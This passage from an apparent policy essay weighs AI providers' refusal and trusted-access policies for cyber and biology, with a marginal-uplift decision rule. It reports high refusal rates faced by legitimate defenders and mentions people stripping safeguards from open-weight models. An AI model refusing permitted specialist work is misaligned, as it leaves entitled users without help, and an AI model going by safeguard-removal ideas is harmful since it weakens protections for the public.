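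A limit on cumulative capability uplift offers some protection against a dishonest institution if it still applies after verification and covers the whole organisation.

### Work that moves to other models

Refused users, including attackers, can go elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash against Fable 5's restrictions. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that people may modify open-weight models to remove their safeguards, or use AI to rebuild restricted biological tools from published research. IDM reported that Anthropic expects cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities soon.

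Trusted access partly answers this objection because it keeps honest specialists on a service that can monitor them, which a blanket refusal doesn't. The decision rule also accounts for alternatives. If another model would give an attacker the same help, the added chance of success is zero and the provider should answer. If the attacker would have a 7% chance of success with an open model and a 10% chance with the provider's, the added chance is 3 percentage points. The expected harm of giving part 5 to an unverified user is then $300,000, so refusing still makes sense until the open model improves further.

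The delay helps most where defenders can use it. A software flaw that they fix in those months stays fixed after attackers get an equally capable model. The delay achieves less in biology, unless someone uses it to build lasting defences such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders.
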